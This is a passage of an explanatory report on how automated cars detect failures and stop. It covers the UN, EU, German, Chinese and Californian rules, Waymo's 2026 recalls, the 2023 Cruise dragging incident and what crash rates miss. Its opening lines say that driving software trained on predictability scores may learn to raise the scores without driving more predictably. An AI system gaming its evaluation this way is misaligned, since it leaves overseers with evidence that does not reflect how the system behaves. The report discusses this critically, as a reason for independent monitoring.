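Training can also make evidence circular. If engineers train the driving software to score well on the Predictability channels, it may learn to raise the scores without becoming easier for people to anticipate. Shinde and colleagues therefore want an independent monitor to assess how the car actually drives. For Transferability, they require separate fault-injection tests and tests with real hardware, because a simulator that shares the driving software's assumptions can't reveal where those assumptions are wrong.

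## What approval rules require

Manufacturers produce most of the evidence about their own fallbacks, and approval rules determine how much of it an authority can examine. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems. They require a vehicle to respond to its own failures and come to a stop, but set few thresholds for how quickly or reliably it must do so. The manufacturer must choose most of the thresholds itself and defend them in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough.

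### Two UN texts with different dates

The forum, WP.29, works under two treaties and approved largely the same technical requirements under both. Regulation No. 185 falls under the 1958 Agreement, which the EU, Japan and South Korea apply. Under that agreement, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it, and members recognise one another's approvals, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under the 1998 Agreement, whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that each country can write into its own law.

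WP.29 established the GTR on 24 June by a consensus vote of eleven countries and the EU, with three abstentions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The vote did not make the GTR binding on any manufacturer. Next, each member either starts incorporating some or all of the text or gives WP.29 written notice of why it can't, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

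As of early December 2026, Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the draft on 30 July 2026. Unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that the secretary of the working party behind the text also expected January. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* described entry into force as roughly a month away, but the treaty procedure takes longer.

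### What the vehicle must do after a failure

Both texts apply from level 3 upwards and cover failures as well as ordinary driving and critical traffic situations. The manufacturer must describe in the safety case how each automated feature responds to a failure. GlobalAutoRegs lists the possible responses in the final amendments: fallback operation, redundancy, diversity of systems, or removal of automated driving functions. A car that stops changing lanes after losing its rear view would be removing a function, similar to the limits an ability graph sets.

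The general benchmark is that the ADS must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". This works reasonably well for a burst tyre, which human drivers also handle, but it gives little guidance on a frozen lidar or a failed driving computer, which have no close human equivalent. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, objected that the draft gave no objective way to measure the benchmark.

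Experts have also not fully settled what an ADS must detect. In May 2026 they considered a proposal to include animals in the definition of "other road users". An annex already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether the change would require an ADS to respond to insects, and the group postponed the decision.

The rules divide automated features into two types. An ADSF-1 feature may rely on a "fallback user", a person who takes over when the system signals them to. An ADSF-2 feature's fallback does not need a fallback user, although there may be people in the vehicle. A level 4 robotaxi would use an ADSF-2 feature.

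Draft guidance suggested that ADSF-2 features could meet a lower standard than the other feature type for their final stop. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE International disagrees and proposes requiring both types to aim to stop in a safe location, in compliance with traffic rules, after leaving the ODD. SAE's position makes more sense for driverless vehicles, since nobody on board can move the car after a poor stop. A few days later, another proposal recommended leaving out the explanation of how the two types differ because the working group had not fully explored the question. GlobalAutoRegs records that the experts left the question for the next phase of work.

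### The mitigated risk condition

During the final drafting of the UN texts, a proposal replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in an annex with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". "Mitigated risk condition" is the UN's name for the end state. The newer term is weaker, since a stop can mitigate a risk without reducing it to the minimum. It avoids part of Walker Smith's objection to "minimal risk" but doesn't specify how much a stop must reduce the risk.

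The requirements specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or where. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a proposal for the guidance, the vehicle may stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the motorway, or drive to the nearest parking space, depending on the situation and what it can still do. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* contains one of the few numbers, a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s² in an annex table on fallbacks, which is also the braking rate in the earlier van example.

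China's new national standard, GB 44721:2026, is more specific about where a vehicle must stop. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a level 4 vehicle must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its current lane, depending on the severity of the failure, and switch on its hazard lights. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. An authority can check whether the stopping place matched the severity of the failure, and if a car stops in a traffic lane after a minor fault, the manufacturer has to explain why it did not get further.

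### Recording and reporting

The UN rules require a data storage system for automated driving, and each country decides who may read the data. The final amendments make images mandatory from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after the recorded event. If the fault is the recorded event, the images cover the whole four-second stop from 50 km/h in the earlier example, but miss the last 2.5 seconds of a stop from 130 km/h. If another vehicle hits the stationary car two minutes later, images from around that collision will not show why the car stopped, so investigators would need a separate record of the original fault.

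Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles in service and report certain events to the authorities. In the draft that NHTSA published in January 2026, the criteria for a serious event included an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considered both too broad, since someone who gets a bandage from a pharmacy might count as injured, and a slight knock to a sensor might leave an automated car undrivable. The objection to the injury criterion is fair, but a slight knock that disables a car is useful to anyone studying fallbacks because it reveals a part with too little backup.

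Another reportable event is a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one is necessary. In April 2026 SAE International pointed out, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, that the regulation does not require a report when a vehicle reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place, or when it comes into conflict with other road users on the way. The regulation also does not define an unsafe place. SAE's proposed revision of the guidance kept the four existing cases that call for a report and did not add these two.

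Suppose one company's cars pull onto the shoulder 1,000 times and another's stop in the left lane of a motorway 1,000 times. Neither company has a failure to report in this category. If a driver crashes into one of the cars in the left lane, the collision may be reportable as a separate event, but the reports would not have shown the danger beforehand.

Later changes do not appear to have closed the gap. The June amendments in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) cover fallback requirements, data recording and editorial corrections, but do not mention reports on unsafe stops. The guidance can't extend the duty on its own, because GlobalAutoRegs describes it as explaining the rules without adding obligations. It is also unfinished, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as a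 possible adoption date. A working group has in-service reporting on its agenda for a meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, so the rules may still change.

### The EU, Germany and California

The EU, Germany and California also require driverless vehicles to detect failures and stop, but they differ in what they add to that.

| Rules | What the vehicle has to detect | What it then has to do | Records and reports |
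|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Its own malfunctions and the limits of its ODD | Perform an MRM and reach an MRC | Manufacturer reports in-use data to the approval authority |
| Germany | Technical faults, system limits and a lost radio link | Stop in the safest possible place with hazard lights on | Vehicle alerts its supervisor, keeper stores data for the federal authority |
| California | Failure of the autonomous technology | Be able to come to a complete stop | Permit holder reports to the state, and certain crashes go to NHTSA |

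*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to vehicles that carry people or goods in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and to automated valet parking. Its definitions include all three triggers for a fallback. "Failure scenarios" involve broken components, "operational safety" covers missed detections and disturbances such as fog, and the vehicle's control strategy may include a response to reaching the edge of its ODD. The technical annex calls for the vehicle to stop in the safest possible place, with a target deceleration of no more than 4 m/s² except after severe failures.

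The EU regulation also defines the role of remote staff unusually precisely. A "remote intervention operator" may confirm a manoeuvre that the stationary vehicle proposes and, after an MRM, may ask the vehicle to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, but must not drive it. Waymo's tool for moving a vehicle out of a lane at 3 km/h resembles this arrangement, while Tesla's remote driving would fall outside the role.

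*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026, mainly for valet parking. Until then, a manufacturer could register no more than 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type a year in the EU. The European Commission chose to lift this limit first for valet parking. The amendment caps the speed at 30 km/h and requires the car to go directly to an MRC when it detects misuse or damage. It does not require an MRC when a brief positioning error makes the car appear to leave its ODD, which prevents some unnecessary stops.

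The duty to stop after damage covers only damage that the car "recognises", so a car that does not detect a bent wheel does not have to stop for it. Poor observability therefore makes this duty easier to meet, unless another requirement obliges the manufacturer to show that the car detects such damage.

A similar problem affects one of the valet parking tests. To check collision avoidance, testers place the "smallest relevant object" in the car's path, for example behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. The amendment defines this object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking feature can detect, and the manufacturer specifies it. A manufacturer whose sensors miss small children could name a larger object and pass. The definition doesn't prevent this, but the approval authority can do so by requiring additional scenarios.

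In Germany, the Road Traffic Act requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off a driverless vehicle from outside and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. Kröger and Brettin note that the rules call the automated driving system the vehicle's "technical equipment". This equipment must alert the supervisor immediately if its functions deteriorate. When the vehicle stops in a minimal-risk condition, the supervisor has to contact the passengers and take steps to protect traffic.

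The vehicle must also stop if it loses its radio link to the supervisor. This keeps a car from driving on when nobody can help it, but a mobile network outage could then stop every car in the area at once, which is a common-cause failure. A rule that let cars finish a trip, or at least reach a parking place, would reduce that danger.

German recording duties cover more events than the UN category for failed stops. The keeper of the vehicle, who is responsible for its use, has to store data when the supervisor intervenes, a near-accident occurs, the car swerves unexpectedly or its operation is disrupted. An unsafe stop in a lane would probably leave a record even if no crash followed. However, the federal authority receives the data only if it requests them, so a record does not guarantee that anyone examines it.

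California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, an online glossary of the field's legal terms, a company with a deployment permit has to meet conditions on its safety case, reporting and dealings with first responders. The state's Vehicle Code requires the vehicle to have a system that alerts the operator to a failure, and to be able to come to a complete stop if the operator doesn't take control. That provision doesn't specify where the vehicle must stop. The Code also requires the vehicle to keep sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, compared with the 7 seconds of earlier images in the UN rules.

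Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the manufacturer must pass it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. These notices can reveal faults the car never detected, because police officers don't depend on its sensors, but they cover only what officers see. NHTSA's nationwide reporting order concerns crashes, so it wouldn't cover a dangerous stop that didn't lead to a crash.

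### How much the authorities test

In March 2026, a co-chair of the working group told WP.29 that the UN rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The rules also have no single "bright-line" performance metric (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Authorities review the manufacturer's safety case and can check parts of it on a test track, but the rules set no separate pass mark for observability or controllability.

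This approach makes sense because a shuttle on a fixed route and a lorry on a motorway need different fallbacks, and a manufacturer could tune a vehicle to pass a short list of known tests. An authority also can't watch nearly enough fallbacks on a test track to establish a success rate. The manufacturer has to supply the rest of the trials, mostly from simulation, so the UN rules sensibly set requirements for the credibility of simulations.

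Without common thresholds, however, two authorities may accept very different evidence. One might require 3,000 injected sensor faults and another only 300 before approving the same car. Mutual recognition then extends the approval based on weaker evidence to other countries. Switzerland asked whether a provision on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to authorities receiving an approval from abroad, and the United Kingdom's representative explained that it applied only to the authority granting the approval.

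The Alliance for Automotive Innovation raises a different problem for the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and federal standards must be objective and measurable. It argues that a review of internal processes sets no minimum level of safety and depends on the reviewer's judgement. This is a strong argument for measurable requirements, although the Alliance has an interest in its members having less to document. Regulators could start with fallbacks by requiring each manufacturer to publish the share of injected faults that its vehicle detects before the deadline, the share of fallbacks that succeed, and where the vehicle stops, even before they agree on minimum values.

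## What driverless fleets have shown on public roads

On public roads, fallbacks must handle faults and scenes that no engineer selected in advance. Since 2023, driverless cars have driven into closed lanes, slowed for floodwater without stopping, pulled over with an injured person underneath, and stopped in such numbers that they blocked streets. Many of these failures caused no collision, so they barely affect the crash rates that operators publish.

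### Construction zones in spring 2026

Between 11 April and 18 May 2026, 13 Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reports that one car in Phoenix passed signs for a closed ramp and drove into a planned construction zone. Five more did so eight days later. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

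Waymo says the Bay Area entries may have happened because the ADS failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Better perception would address the first problem, but not the second, in which a car might detect the cones and still steer between them to avoid a merging lorry. That would require changing how the ADS prioritises hazards. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger who recalled that the car "started freaking out" as it approached a point where lanes merged. This would fit a conflict between hazards, but a passenger can't tell what the software had detected.

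The defect also allowed cars to keep driving at speed once they were inside a construction zone. By then workers, barriers and machines may be in view, so a car that missed the first cones has more evidence of where it is. As part of Waymo's remedy, new software slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, which is a sensible response when the evidence is weak.

The software update also improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and changed the response to emergency vehicles. Outside the car, Waymo improved its information on planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. The first version of the recall report, which NHTSA received on 17 June, contained only a general promise of better software and procedures. The details came in an amendment on 2 July, a week after Waymo had begun to resume freeway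 driving.

Waymo reported that 100 per cent of the recalled vehicles had the defect because they all ran the affected software. The shared software helps explain why the entries came in groups of five and seven on single days. When one car misreads a closure, the next car with the same software may well misread it too. The operator can prevent the second entry by warning the fleet, but only if the first car, a remote agent or someone on the road reports the first entry.

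### Closed lanes in autumn 2026

The June remedy did not end the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo listed eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In the last three, cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed, even though Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

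The timing is poor evidence that the November update made things worse. At the earlier rate of eight incidents in 37 days, the chance of three or more in the next three days is about 3 per cent if incidents are independent. But the three cars that entered closed lanes on the same day may have met the same closure, which would make them closer to one incident than to three. The update was still insufficient, because cars entered closed lanes after it.

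It is also hard to tell how much the June remedy helped. Waymo counted 13 entries in 38 days in spring and 11 in 40 days in autumn, but the fleet had grown and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. A fair comparison requires the number of closures the cars encountered, or at least their freeway mileage, and the June report includes neither.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) responded by barring Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). One of its reasons was that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates this to 5 November, whereas the recall has three entries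 on 9 November. Both dates could be right, because the recall also includes eight earlier incidents, which run up to 6 November.

The DMV's order applies to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo can apparently still test a repair on the restricted freeways with a human driver on board. The restriction remains until Waymo corrects the problems, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports.

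Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that the company had halted freeway rides in California over safety. Waymo filed the closed-lane recall on 19 November and is still developing a permanent remedy.

Taking the cars off freeways is a crude but reliable measure because freeways are marked on a map, so a car can detect that limit much more easily than a closure that began an hour ago. In effect, the DMV and Waymo narrowed the ODD from outside after the cars' own monitoring failed to detect its practical limits.

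### Why the vehicle counts differ

News reports give different figures for the number of recalled cars, partly because Waymo has filed several recalls while its fleet was growing.

| Recall | Date filed | Vehicles | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Affected vehicles, all already updated |
| Flooded lanes | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Vehicles capable of driverless operation |
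| Construction zones | 17 June 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth-generation vehicles capable of driverless freeway operation |
| Closed freeway lanes | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth- and sixth-generation vehicles |

The November closed-lane recall covers 4,488 vehicles. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gave 3,871 for November, but that number matches the June recall and was probably carried over from it. Rivers believes the second November recall, on manual traffic control, covers the same 4,488 vehicles.

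Recall counts show how many cars ran the affected software, so a larger recall doesn't mean that more cars misbehaved. The June and November recalls over construction and closed lanes together list only 24 entries.

### Slowing for a flood without stopping

The flood recall concerns a failure at a later step in the fallback, when the ADS responds to a hazard it has detected. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow down, but not stop.

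Slowing down helps only if the car decides what to do before it reaches the water. If it cannot judge the depth until it is 20 metres away, the 39 km/h limit from the dirty-camera example applies. A car that slows only from 100 to 60 km/h would enter the water.

As an interim measure, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and NHTSA records that all the affected cars had these changes by 20 April. The cars would then encounter fewer floods, but they could still respond to one as inadequately as before. For example, weather limits would not keep a car away from a street flooded by a burst water main in dry weather.

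### Instructions from police officers

A human driver usually understands that a police officer can override the ordinary rules of the road. In one of the incidents behind California's freeway ban, a Waymo tried to pass a police "traffic break" on Highway 280. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that in a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that someone can clear debris or a crash ahead. Rivers reports that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

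A car can detect every vehicle in a traffic break and still misinterpret the situation. If its software treats the patrol car as a slow, erratic driver, it may classify passing on the shoulder as a way to avoid a hazard. The clear road ahead is also misleading, because the traffic break cleared it and people may be working there.

The second November recall concerns manually directed junctions. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision after a Waymo had followed an officer's directions and its view of the officer was then temporarily blocked. Waymo completed a software update on 6 November, before filing the recall.

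An officer still matters after disappearing from view, like the deer in the Apollo simulation. The officer's instruction remains valid when a bus drives between the officer and the car, so the ADS has to remember it, but it can't do so forever. If the officer signals "stop" and then leaves, a car that waits for a new signal will block the junction. Engineers have to decide what ends an instruction, such as another signal from the officer or traffic lights that are working again with no officer in sight.

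Waymo's school-bus recall also concerned cars that didn't stay stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or were stopping, for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had failed. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

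A recall fixes the problem only if the new software also works in scenes that differ from the ones that prompted it. An updated car may wait correctly behind a school bus on a straight road but fail at a junction where a lorry hides the bus's stop arm. Engineers would have to test the update on many variations of the scene, and the fleet's later record is an additional check.

### The Cruise collision

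In the most serious known case, the fallback manoeuvre injured a pedestrian. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. It stopped, then moved off again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, traced the second movement to the ADS's misclassification of the collision. The ADS had classified it as an impact on the car's side, when the pedestrian was underneath, and the software responded to side impacts by leaving the traffic lane. Her feet and lower legs remained visible to a side camera, but the ADS did not classify or track her as a pedestrian after the initial contact.

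The brakes, steering and motor all did what the ADS commanded, so the car was fully controllable in the mechanical sense. But its estimate of the situation was wrong, and its capable fallback then made the outcome worse by moving the car, which would have stayed where it was if it could only brake in its lane.

The case also shows a limit of the earlier formula for comparing stopping places, R = m + hT. The risk of the manoeuvre, m, rises sharply if a person may be under the car. An ADS that uses the same value of m before and after a collision will choose the shoulder both times.

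Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that a car would remain stationary after a collision of this kind. The DMV had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits. However, a car that never moves after contact will also block a lane after hitting a plastic bin. Under an adapted version of the earlier rule for alarms, if moving with someone underneath is 1,000 times as harmful as staying put needlessly, the car should stay whenever the probability that someone is there exceeds about 0.1 per cent. After an unexplained impact, an ADS whose cameras can't see under the car will rarely be certain enough that nobody is there.

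Remote staff cannot see under the car either, but people at the scene can, so waiting for them is reasonable even when it holds up traffic for several minutes.

### Many cars stopping at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the backlog of confirmation requests described earlier left some waiting in the road. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

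Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. This suggests that most crossings went well, but a small share of failures could still block the city's streets. If only one crossing in 50 had led to a long wait, about 140 approaches to junctions would have been blocked.

The cars had correctly detected that the traffic lights were out, so the failure was in the last part of the sequence, where a stopped car depends on remote staff. Waymo later gave the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions without working lights more decisively.

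In 2026, many of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis in the Chinese city of Wuhan also stopped on the road, reportedly because of a system failure. A city-wide power cut and a failure in a service that all the cars use can each be a common cause of many cars stopping. The operator can't prevent a power cut, but it can decide how much its cars depend on a shared service and what they do when it fails.

Coincidence can't explain large groups of stopped cars. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 stops independently once in 10,000 hours, for half an hour, then on average 0.05 cars are stopped at any moment, and even two at once are rare. A hundred at once must have a shared cause, which duplicate computers and brakes in each car do nothing to prevent.

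Simultaneous stops also change what counts as a good stopping place. One car waiting in a lane may delay a few drivers, but 20 cars on the same avenue can close it to ambulances. An ADS can't account for this without information about the other cars. The operator could send the cars to different side streets, but only while its connection to them works, so each car also needs a default that keeps junctions and emergency routes clear.

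### What crash rates measure

Waymo's driverless cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious or worse injuries than human benchmarks over 56.7 million miles, according to a peer-reviewed study by the company's researchers published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Rivers cites a newer company figure of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes. The peer-reviewed data end in January 2025, so they don't cover the 2026 incidents.

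These results are good evidence about ordinary driving, which accounts for almost all of the distance, but they provide little evidence about fallbacks because fallbacks are rare. In an invented example, a fleet drives 100 million kilometres at an average of 30 km/h. It needs a fallback once every 10,000 hours, or about 333 times in total, and has 100 injury crashes unrelated to fallbacks. Human drivers would have 500 injury crashes over the same distance.

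| Share of fallbacks that end in an injury crash | Crashes during fallbacks | All injury crashes | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 100 | 80% fewer |
| 1% | 3 | 103 | 79% fewer |
| 10% | 33 | 133 | 73% fewer |

Making the fallback a hundred times more dangerous lowers the headline result only from 80 to 73 per cent. The difference between the first two rows would be undetectable, because a total of about 100 crashes typically varies by about ten through chance.

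In its recall report, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet with the same defect would have, on average, between 0.6 and 6 such collisions over the 56.7 million miles in Waymo's study. The fleet could easily have a low crash rate even though it responded dangerously to one kind of impact.

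Crash counts also omit failures that, by luck, caused no crash. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026. If each entry into a closed lane had the same independent chance of a collision, 11 entries without a collision would be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a chance of up to 24 per cent. The record is therefore weak evidence that the next entry will be safe, especially as workers may be in the lane.

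A stopped car can cause harm that never appears in its crash record. It can delay a fire engine by forcing it to take another route, and a driver who swerves around it may hit someone else. Waymo's crash study doesn't report comparable rates for stoppages, retrievals or blocked emergency vehicles, so it can't show whether fewer crashes come with more obstruction.

### What a count of stops leaves out

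A count of stops combines successful fallbacks with failures, though it may seem a more direct measure. A stop may be the right response to a failed sensor, an unnecessary reaction to a false alarm, or a wait for remote staff. The count also omits cars that should have stopped but didn't. Waymo's 24 entries into construction zones and closed lanes would therefore not have made its record look worse by this measure, and might have made it look better, because stopping at the cones would have added to the count.

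Two invented fleets show how misleading the total can be. Each drives a million kilometres and meets 50 situations in which it should stop.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 90 | 30 |
| Necessary stops | 48 | 20 |
| Unnecessary stops | 42 | 10 |
| Missed stops | 2 | 30 |

Fleet A is probably safer, because Fleet B misses 15 times as many necessary stops. Fleet B stops a third as often and causes fewer needless obstructions, so a city that counts only the cars blocking its streets would prefer it. Fleet A's 42 unnecessary stops are still a real fault, especially if many of them are in traffic lanes.

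The number of retrievals is somewhat more informative, because sending someone to the car usually means that neither the ADS nor remote staff could move it. But an operator can lower this number by letting damaged cars keep driving, which may be more dangerous than leaving them on a shoulder. It can also leave firefighters and police to move the cars, and their interventions may not appear in the company's own figures.

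Dividing such counts by distance makes them comparable only if the fleets drive in similar conditions. Ten blocked emergency vehicles per million kilometres may be a poor result in a quiet suburb but a better one in a city centre, where the cars meet many more emergency vehicles. A rate per encounter is more useful for these cases, as a rate per closure passed would be for the freeway incidents.

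Missed stops are the hardest to count because the car's log may show an ordinary trip. Another driver filmed the error in the Highway 280 case, but on an empty road at night, a car could enter and leave a closed lane without anyone recording a failure. An operator can look for such cases by comparing its cars' routes with road agencies' closure records, provided those records accurately show when and where each lane was closed.
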